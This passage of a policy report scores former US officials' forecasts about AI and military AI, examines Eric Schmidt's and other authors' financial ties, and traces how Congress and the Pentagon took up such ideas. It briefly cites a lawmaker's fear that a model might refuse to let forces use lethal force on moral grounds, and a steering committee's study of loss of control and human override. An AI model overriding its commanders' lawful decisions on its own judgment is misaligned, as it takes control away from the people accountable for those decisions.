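Milley's forecast is hard to score because he didn't say what he was counting. Army Times (2024) quoted his guess that "maybe 25% to a third" of the American armed forces would be robotic in 10 to 15 years. If each robot counts as one soldier, a force of about 1.3 million active-duty troops would need roughly 430,000 robots to reach a quarter and 650,000 to reach a third. American companies already make 300,000 to 400,000 drones a year by Petraeus and Flanagan's figures, so the Pentagon could reach that range by buying two years' output of small, cheap aircraft.

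The result is very different when measured by spending. The $54.6 billion that the president requested for autonomous warfare in 2027 is at most about 5 percent of a defense budget of more than $1 trillion. Milley probably meant something closer to the share of jobs done by robots. He told the same audience that the number of human troops would probably fall, according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024). MeriTalk reported that on another occasion he described an air force without pilots and a navy without sailors, but added that the change wouldn't be complete. The forecast is ambitious by that measure, but it runs until 2039.

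NSCAI's deadline was a goal, so missing it doesn't show that the commissioners forecast badly. NSCAI defined an AI-ready military as one whose members had baseline digital literacy and the infrastructure and software for "ubiquitous AI integration" in training, exercises and operations. The Maven targeting system met part of that description. But if the reports Graylin cites are right, planners were still using an outdated model for the Iran operations in 2026, so AI was far from ubiquitous. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* set a looser goal, which required only the "foundations" for widespread use to be in place by 2025. On a generous reading, the Pentagon met that goal.

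### The evidence on timing

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of at least 16 hours.

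METR can't say how far above 16 hours the horizon is, because it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails fairly often. When a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one lucky success can change it a lot.

Extrapolating past the ceiling gives a wide range of dates. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 but 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and several later estimates are near four months. Starting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, models would reach a month-long horizon in

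- January 2027, if the horizon doubles every 89 days;
- about May 2027, if it doubles every four months;
- January 2028, if it doubles every 196 days.

Even a model that reached it would fail half of those month-long software tasks, and might do much worse on work that can't be scored automatically.

Benchmark scores rose very quickly in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Much of a score can therefore depend on the supporting software. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

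QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors.

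The laboratories also say that AI now does a good part of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. But Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

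The evidence does not yet show AI research repeatedly doubling its speed. METR's study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled, but that is one company over one year. Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Both findings could be right if the fastest progress is in models that companies haven't released. They would also fit a single increase in speed that soon levels off.

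### Next year or 2050

Recent forecasts for superintelligence or AGI differ by more than twenty years. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He thought AI was in many ways already superintelligent in mathematics but still lacked some common sense. The next month, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported on experts who say superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year". Because it says only "may", that forecast wouldn't really be wrong if superintelligence took longer.

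The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80 percent chance. If that panelist also expects a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 in the worlds where it comes before 2100, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

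0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent.

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

The institute's definition is also demanding. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a system that surpassed nearly all mathematicians but only average lawyers would not qualify. This explains part of the difference from Turner, who used "superintelligence" more loosely. It doesn't explain the difference from Schmidt's consensus, which was that AI as smart as the smartest person in each field would arrive about twenty years sooner, so those two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

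The survey took place in April and May 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics. The institute has since said that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to move the dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear, because high test scores may not carry over to every office job.

### Whose forecasts people remember

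Eleven of the sixteen entries in the table come from Schmidt, alone or with Xu, so the table is much better evidence of his record than of former officials' records in general. Sullivan, Mitre, Chorev, Predd and Stokes give no date for AGI, so events can't prove them wrong.

Reporters tend to choose the most striking version of a forecast and leave out the hedges, which makes the speaker sound surer than he was. Milley offered a "guess", but the Axios article says that robots "will comprise" up to a third of the force. At Harvard, Schmidt said "the belief is that this is coming", but the student newspaper reported it as his own prediction.

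Deadlines also bias the record against the boldest forecasters. A forecast for the next year can be checked decades before a forecast for 2050, so the forecasts that have come due are mostly the rash ones. Only two questions have a clear result, one about programmers' jobs and one about mathematics, which is far too few to show whether Schmidt forecasts better than anyone else.

### How the skeptics have done

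Skeptics' claims should be tested in the same way. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, said that the doomers' predictions had been wrong, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. Lovely reports both remarks in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, and describes many people's disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Krishnan's claim was wrong when he made it, because Schmidt's consensus extended to 2030 and one disappointing model in 2025 couldn't settle the matter.

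The skeptics gained some support at the end of 2025, when the research group AI Futures moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The group's *AI 2027* scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but that remark contains no forecast to score. The rapid gains of 2026 came soon after the group pushed its date back.

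The clearest forecast of a long timeline in the former officials' own works is the NSCAI draft's statement that AGI is "decades away". If AGI arrives in 2050, as the institute's median expert expects, it will have come 29 years after the draft. The commission's staff will then have been far more accurate than their chairman's friends in San Francisco, but they will have been badly wrong if AGI arrives by 2030.

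An official could compare the two camps sooner. He could ask each to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI will complete a month-long software project without help, or that a laboratory will train a new model without human researchers. Turner and the institute's experts would probably give very different numbers, and he would know within about a year whose were better.

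## The authors' financial and corporate ties

Eric Schmidt made most of the forecasts with a deadline, and he has also owned stakes in companies that could profit from the policies he recommends. Several other authors have run AI or weapons companies or gone to work for them. Federal law limits what an adviser with such a stake may do while serving on a government commission, because he could steer official advice to benefit his own business. A retired official who later joins a company is a private citizen, and readers of his essays often know only the ties that the editor prints under his name.

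### What Schmidt owned while he advised the government

Schmidt led the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and the NSCAI from 2018 to 2021. He was also a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2020, and in June 2022 Northrop put his Alphabet stock at about $5.3 billion. At that value, a policy that raised the share price by 1 percent would have made him about $53 million richer. At an NSCAI conference in 2019, he introduced a Google executive and Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center. He joked that he worked "with, and for, both of them," then said he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest.

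His smaller investments were harder to see. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI startups, and the news site Protocol published its own investigation a week later. In a letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Warren (2022), Elizabeth Warren drew on both reports to ask whether the Pentagon had enforced its ethics rules. She named three companies:

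- Beacon, which uses AI in freight logistics, had a personal investment from Schmidt.
- Rebellion Defense, a military software contractor, had money from his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. The Air Force had selected it to receive up to $950 million in contracts.
- Duality Technologies, another Innovation Endeavors investment, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the NSCAI.

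The $950 million is a ceiling, so Rebellion may have earned less than that. The 2021 Air Force contract that Northrop mentions was worth $1.5 million. But Warren's main complaint doesn't depend on the size of any one contract. The NSCAI wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year, and Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies.

Owning AI stock while calling for more AI research is probably legal. The criminal statute that Warren cited bars advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Lawyers usually apply the phrase to matters like a contract, a grant or a rule for one industry. A call for more research spending is generally too broad to count. Schmidt would have had to stay out of a discussion of Rebellion's contract, but he could urge Congress to spend more on military AI. A spokesperson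 for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the nonprofit Schmidt founded after the commission closed, told Northrop that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict.

Outsiders can't easily check these ties. Schmidt had told the government about Beacon, but the public didn't learn of the connection until CNBC reported it. A court ordered the NSCAI to open its meetings and records only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued. Even then, the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure, which was far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, according to *Playing Both Sides*, an article by an EPIC lawyer (Winters, 2022).

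The Denver Gazette's *Former Google CEO held stakes in AI companies while consulting federal government* reported no evidence of an ethics breach. Northrop found no evidence that the government gave special treatment to companies the former CEO had invested in. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, since no reporter could compare the 38 pages with the commission's discussions.

*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, says Schmidt's private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019 and presents it as a tie to Chinese AI. He was publicly warning about Chinese AI at the time. This looks hypocritical, but it also makes it harder to argue that he raised the alarm about China to protect his investments. The group's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* fits that argument better. It says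 he and his associates helped shape the law, which subsidizes American chipmaking, and that the law could benefit his network of investments.

### Salaries at the White House and a think tank

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, was indirectly paying the salaries of two employees of the White House science office. According to Northrop, more than a dozen people there had been associated with Schmidt. Winters adds that one of the two employees later became the office's chief of staff, and that the office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Two more officials worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a research center whose board Schmidt chairs.

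The Washington Times (2022) reported that some of the money reached the office through fellowships at the Federation of American Scientists. The office was studying possible AI regulations, so Schmidt, who had large AI investments, was helping to pay people who might influence those regulations. His spokesperson said he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements." Schmidt Futures denied any impropriety and said that 20 organizations had pooled money to help a "chronically underfunded" office.

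This defense has some merit. Federal agencies have borrowed staff from universities and nonprofits for decades, and an office that can't afford a specialist may have to choose between a donor-funded specialist and none. Each of twenty donors also has less influence than a sole donor would. But even with 19 other donors, a fellow who hopes for another Schmidt grant after leaving government has a reason to avoid annoying Schmidt.

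SCSP gets its money from the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, according to Winters. About a dozen NSCAI employees moved to SCSP. SCSP's endorsement of an NSCAI recommendation therefore adds little independent support. Winters also cites an SCSP blog post that dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling," a position that favors the interests of an AI investor.

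In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to a Senate forum, Schmidt introduced himself as the founder of SCSP, which he called a nonpartisan nonprofit. That is accurate, but "founder of a nonprofit" sounds more disinterested than "investor in AI and defense companies." In June 2025 he still had a large part in bringing the industry and the government together. Fortune (2025) wrote that an AI expo in Washington that month "served up his worldview."

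### The drone company

After the NSCAI closed, Schmidt went into the weapons business. Gizmodo relayed a Forbes report that he was quietly building a startup called White Stork to sell attack drones to Ukraine. By June 2024 he had renamed it Project Eagle and was operating through a group of companies that made the venture hard to track, according to DroneXL's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s Stealth Venture Accelerates Development* (2024). UNITED24 Media reported that one of them, Swift Beat, belongs to an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt.

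Schmidt later acknowledged his role publicly. In July 2025 he signed an agreement with Ukraine's defense minister as Swift Beat's chief executive. The company would supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year at cost, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Schmidt would make little or no profit on these sales, but combat experience can help a company sell its weapons elsewhere.

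It seems to have done so in the United States. Military Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon gave Perennial Autonomy, which Schmidt launched as Project Eagle, a three-year contract worth up to $500 million. The company said the award "validates the operational reliability of that technology" in heavily contested environments. Its best-known product is Merops, an interceptor drone it developed for Ukraine to use against Russia's Shahed drones.

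The Army sent 10,000 Merops drones to the Middle East within five days of the start of the war with Iran, according to Censor.NET's *US sends 10,000 interceptor drones tested in combat in Ukraine*. At the quoted price of about $15,000 each, they were worth about $150 million. By October, Merops had become an Army program of record, which gives it a regular place in the service's budget plans. Newdick (2026) reported in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that this took 142 days.

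### The 2024 essay as a test case

Readers of any of these works can ask whether the advice would profit its author, whether he disclosed his interest, and whether the argument holds up if they don't trust him. Milley and Schmidt's *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* is a good example because the advice and the investment are so closely related.

Schmidt could profit from the advice. He and Milley wanted the Pentagon to buy small, cheap drones and give startups a much larger share of its contracts. If the department spends $400 billion a year on contracts, each percentage point of that spending is worth $4 billion. Perennial's contract averages at most $167 million a year, so even a small shift toward startups could transform a company of its size. That doesn't show that the essay won the contract. The war with Iran greatly increased demand for interceptors, and the Army would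 probably have wanted a $15,000 weapon against a $30,000 drone regardless of who recommended it.

Milley and Schmidt partly disclose this interest in the essay. Immediately after recommending support for startups, they say in parentheses that Schmidt "has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies." The disclosure is where readers most need it, and many opinion pieces have none. But "investor" could describe anyone with a few shares, while Schmidt had started a company that made the kind of weapon they were discussing. DroneXL had described that company two months earlier. The author note calls him chair of SCSP and former head of Google. When he and Milley discussed the essay on NPR, the host introduced him only as Google's former chief executive, in Connecticut Public's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future* (2024).

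The note on Milley lists posts at Princeton and Georgetown. Such notes are short and may not include all of an author's paid work.

Readers can assess most of the argument without trusting either man. Anyone can look up how much the five largest contractors receive, and defense analysts can compare the prices of drones and tanks. Bay thought the main theme wasn't new but said the authors' fame would get it noticed. If other people had been making the same argument for two decades, Schmidt's drone company can't be the reason the argument exists.

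Milley and Schmidt's weakest claim is that startups are "generally more innovative" than large contractors and more likely to design the next small drones. They support it mainly with Ukraine's experience, and Schmidt had more to gain from it than from their other claims. Later evidence is mixed. In a Pentagon competition for $300 million in contracts, most of the drone startups failed to produce an aircraft without Chinese parts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, though Schmidt's company was among the winners. The Pentagon still had good reason to look beyond its usual suppliers.

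### Other authors with company ties

Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, according to Transformer. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win. Scale sold the Pentagon help with that integration. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Wang. He relayed and promoted Zuckerberg's proposal that laboratories use most of their compute to serve customers, a rule that would suit Meta, which has billions of users.

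Hendrycks advises Elon Musk's company xAI for a salary of one dollar and holds no equity. He took a similar one-dollar role at Scale in 2024. These terms remove most of his financial motive to favor either company. He might still be reluctant to criticize people who give him access to their companies, one of whom was his co-author. Yet the paper proposes that governments stop projects like xAI's, which an adviser trying to please the company would be unlikely to write.

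Christian Brose is president of Anduril, so his warnings about falling behind in superintelligence also help sell its autonomous weapons. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after retiring as head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. OpenAI gained a director who knew how its future government customers worked. He can explain cyber threats better than most directors, but readers should know about his board seat when he recommends that agencies adopt frontier models.

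Former White House officials have moved to AI companies too. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy for Biden, joined Anthropic, which favors strict chip controls. Dean Ball joined OpenAI a month after he and Ben Buchanan called for mandatory audits of frontier models in an essay. Readers couldn't take his new job into account when the essay came out, which shows a limit of disclosure, though the call for audits did little to favor OpenAI.

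Sullivan took a teaching post at Harvard after leaving office. He helped design the chip controls, so his most obvious interest in them is his reputation. That interest can make a former official as reluctant as an investor to admit a mistake.

Craig Mundie spent much of his career at Microsoft, so *Genesis* had two co-authors from large technology companies. The third co-author, Kissinger, ran a consulting firm. In 2002 he gave up the chairmanship of the 9/11 Commission rather than name his clients. When he called for talks with China on AI, he may have had clients who wanted good relations with Beijing, but the public had no client list to check.

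### The same questions for the major works

| Work | Could the advice profit an author? | What readers could know | Does the argument need trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI final report (2021) | Yes, through federal AI spending | Commissioners' employers, but not all of Schmidt's holdings | Little for slow adoption, more for judgments about China |
| *The Age of AI* (2021) | Indirectly, by making Google's products look important | Schmidt's career at Google | Little, though the choice of examples favors Google |
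| *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) | Possibly, through Kissinger's consulting | That he had clients, but not who they were | Little, since the history is public |
| *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024) | Yes, through drone sales | That Schmidt invested in defense technology | Little, except for the claim about startups |
| *Genesis* (2024) | Possibly, through shares in technology companies | The authors' former jobs | Little for talks with Beijing |
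| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Yes for military AI, no for restraint on superintelligence | Wang's job and Schmidt's public investments | Little, since critics can test the logic |
| *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | Mainly Sullivan's reputation | His record in office | Little, since the assumptions are explicit |

The last column is mostly reassuring because these works reason from public evidence. It is less reassuring when an author asks readers to accept a secret briefing or an unpublished estimate, as Schmidt did in 2026 when he cited "the most recent analysis" of China's lag without saying whose it was.

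### Who pays the think tanks

Transformer reports that RAND and Georgetown's CSET, whose work appears often in this debate, have both received money from Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets its money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focuses on global catastrophes. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

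A foundation influences research by choosing which questions researchers get paid to study. It doesn't earn a return when RAND publishes a paper on AGI, so the problem is different from the one raised by Schmidt's drones. If one donor is worried about superintelligence and pays for much of the work on it, an official may find a dozen reports on AGI and only one on why hospitals can't repair their software. The official could easily take the number of reports as a sign of how likely AGI is.

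Open Philanthropy also has ties to the companies. It once gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Its funding didn't guarantee agreement, though. RAND analysts wrote some of the sharpest criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and CSET thinks American companies rely too heavily on the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

### Whether the race with China is a sales pitch

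Critics also object to how technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. In 2026 Transformer traced how they had used it to win military contracts and fight regulation. Its best example is from 2017. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch," and no such project has come to light.

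The article describes the NSCAI as "stacked with industry insiders." Whittaker and Suchman had made a similar complaint about *The Age of AI*. Jason Matheny, who worked at the commission, and Chhabra and Buchanan went on to hold technology posts under Biden, so the commission's ideas could outlast it even if no one had shown they were right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows how a writer outside government can profit. Shortly after publishing an essay on the need to beat China to AGI, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

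Schmidt's arguments match his interests most closely on antitrust. In 2022, while Google was fighting the Justice Department in court, he told Axios that antitrust was a domestic issue and that the real issue was competing with China. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Northrop that there was an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities, and that he saw an enduring American lead.

Transformer concedes that some advocates of the race are sincere. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and supports the center where the article's author works. The three questions apply here too. The article criticizes a cluster of organizations that its funder supported, which makes it more credible, but it also argues for international cooperation on AI risk, a cause close to that funder's interests. Readers can weigh both facts because the disclosure appears in the article,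 next to the passage it concerns.

The idea of an AI race with China doesn't serve all companies in the same way. Nvidia calls the export controls on chips misguided and would sell more chips without them. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. A senator who ignored everyone with a financial stake would lose the best-informed witnesses on both sides.

### How much a motive matters

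Defenders of men like Schmidt usually argue that the government needs people who have built the technology. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a former defense official, told Northrop that nobody can "hermetically seal the government off from private interests." He wanted careful ethics rules that would not drive such people away. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank and has advised SCSP, pointed out that Schmidt could have spent the money on a yacht. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who worked with Schmidt on China policy, considered him completely sincere.

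Some of the advice would cost its authors money. This is a better defense against the charge of self-interest than their sincerity, because people easily come to believe what it pays them to believe. If governments followed *Superintelligence Strategy*, they would sabotage or deter the kind of project that could make Schmidt's Alphabet shares far more valuable. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes making companies legally responsible for their AI agents, and Wang's customers included companies that build such agents.

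Critics without a financial stake can also be wrong. In 2022 Ding told Northrop that he didn't think AI would have a huge impact on national security or economics in the next decade. Four years later, AI was finding software flaws on a large scale and speeding up the choice of targets in Iran. Ding may still be right that China won't overtake the United States. But an official who trusted him over Schmidt on military AI because Schmidt had investments would have prepared too slowly.

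An author's financial interest matters most when readers can't easily check a claim. The author may still be right, but the interest is a good reason to ask for evidence. Wang's figure for Chinese spending is hard to check because Beijing publishes little about its military AI budget.

The American Economic Association's journals require authors to disclose financial support from interested parties totaling at least $10,000 over three years, as well as relevant paid positions. Foreign policy magazines could ask the same of former officials and print the answers below the author note. For Milley and Schmidt's essay, it would have been enough to add that Schmidt has founded a company that makes military drones.

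## How Washington received these works

Schmidt's investments would matter little if officials ignored his advice. Some have followed similar advice, but it is hard to show that they got it from him. An official can cite a work, borrow its vocabulary or carry out its proposal, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a senator may quote an essay but vote against its proposals, and an agency may do what the essay recommends because its own staff had the same idea.

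### The call for a Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission generally defined AGI as systems that are at least as capable as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is close to Schmidt's demanding one and describes systems far more capable than the software Kissinger described in 2018.

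Former officials helped promote the idea. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair and an assistant secretary of defense in Trump's first term, discussed it with Axios (2025). In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected that the commission wanted a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The criticism has held up fairly well, since analysts have found little sign of a Chinese crash program for AGI.

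Less than four months later, Hendrycks and colleagues published their case against such a project. Congress left the project out of its next annual defense bill, though not necessarily because of the paper. Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars of their own on data centers, so legislators may have seen little need to add public money.

In November 2025 President Trump nevertheless borrowed the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project for a program with a different goal. He launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research, and likened its urgency and ambition to those of the wartime project.

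### MAIM and the hearings

The clearest endorsement of MAIM came from the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's own organization, so it is not evidence of wider support. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the strategy the "boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. The best-known rejections came from analysts at RAND and MIRI who, like Krovi, had no power to adopt or refuse the strategy.

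Congress did hear related arguments. In June 2025, Beall (2025), who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, testified at a House select committee hearing on China that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". MAIM has a similar premise, that a bid for superintelligence endangers the country making it. But Beall suggested the United States might need a treaty with China, which is closer to Kissinger's remedy. He also wanted the country to "dominate" through deployment and deregulation, as many advocates of racing do.

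The other witnesses started from different assumptions. Clark (2025), in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, testified for Anthropic that the United States could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless developers also got safety right. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, treated the scope of the competition as uncertain. Fox Business reported in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* that members of both parties were adamant that the United States must lead. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the talk was orchestrated rhetoric about winning, though he heard some excellent questions.

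A witness's statement shows what a committee heard, which may be very different from what its members accepted. Seven months later, the framing of AI as a race to be won was still common. Pottinger (2026) used it before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. He had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, so Congress was hearing former officials on both sides of the question.

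At a House roundtable in April 2026, members raised their own concerns about AI, according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One congressman feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. A third feared that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force on moral grounds. Members also discussed fears of destruction, but a legislator with all these concerns could easily spend a whole session on AI without considering how to deter a rival's superintelligence project.

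### The Pentagon's steering committee

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, brought AGI into American law as a subject for officials to study. It required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, and the other members would include the services' second-ranking officers.

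The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee a great deal to do. It must

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models and agents to chips modeled on the brain;
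- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and prepare defenses against their use of it;
- study how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it;
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

These duties cover much of what Mitre asked the Senate to consider, especially technological surprise and loss of control. But Congress did not direct the committee to study whether a race for AGI could start a war, the danger MAIM is supposed to manage. The wording about adversaries concerns defending against AI they are already using. A planner might stretch the word "options" to cover sabotaging an unfinished project, but the section does not require that.

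Congress also left AGI undefined, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". The committee's conclusions about timing will depend heavily on the definition it picks.

### Who deserves credit for it

Senator Mike Rounds introduced the likely forerunner of Section 1535 in July 2025. His bill called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate's defense bill kept that name, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*, but negotiators dropped the name from the final version.

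Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims that it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" and reports that the final text combined ideas from the two. If that claim is accurate, a former senior official did influence the provision, because ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman and under secretary of the Army. But he did so through lobbying, and he wrote none of the books or essays.

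Mitre may also have been an influence. Rounds chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre testify on AGI four months before Rounds introduced his bill. NSCAI, however, had already recommended a similar body, a steering committee on emerging technology under the same two Pentagon leaders and a senior intelligence official. Congress may have taken the design from NSCAI and the subject from RAND, but the section cites neither.

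Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the Pentagon had set up the committee. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may already have been meeting. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. Even if it started on time, it might meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. Basumallik and his co-authors warned that busy leaders could hand the work to subordinates, who might produce an acceptable report without addressing the hard disagreements.

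Some members of Congress have kept pressing the Pentagon on AGI. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee. In June, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a Pentagon AGI preparedness initiative in an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33. The committee lasts until December 31, 2027, which leaves eleven months after its report to put any conclusions into practice.

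### Proposals that came closer to becoming policy

NSCAI's 2021 report has the clearest record of influence among these works. Transformer traces two of its recommendations: tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, and Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, was among the people behind them.

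Later proposals only partly match what Congress enacted. The same defense act requires a task force on AI "sandboxes", and Mitre had asked for something similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes these sandboxes as isolated computing environments for experiments and training.

| Proposal | What the government did | How close it came |
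|---|---|---|
| NSCAI: tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | Controls on chips and equipment in October 2022 | Close, with help from a veteran of the commission |
| NSCAI: five times as much Pentagon spending on AI | Budget requests rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 | Slightly more than double |
| Mitre: let military operators experiment with AI | A task force on sandboxes, due by April 2026 | Close, with no known link |
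| Milley and Schmidt: buy new technology faster | A June 2026 order to review procurement so that new AI models arrive quickly | The same direction, for AI models |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deter bids for superintelligence by threat of sabotage | No such duty for the steering committee | Not adopted there |

The military reformers had an easier case to make because Pentagon leaders already wanted speed. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and his co-authors quote, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Milley and Schmidt would welcome the emphasis on speed, but they had also asked for continual testing, which the Pentagon could leave out.

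### The administration's doubts in 2025

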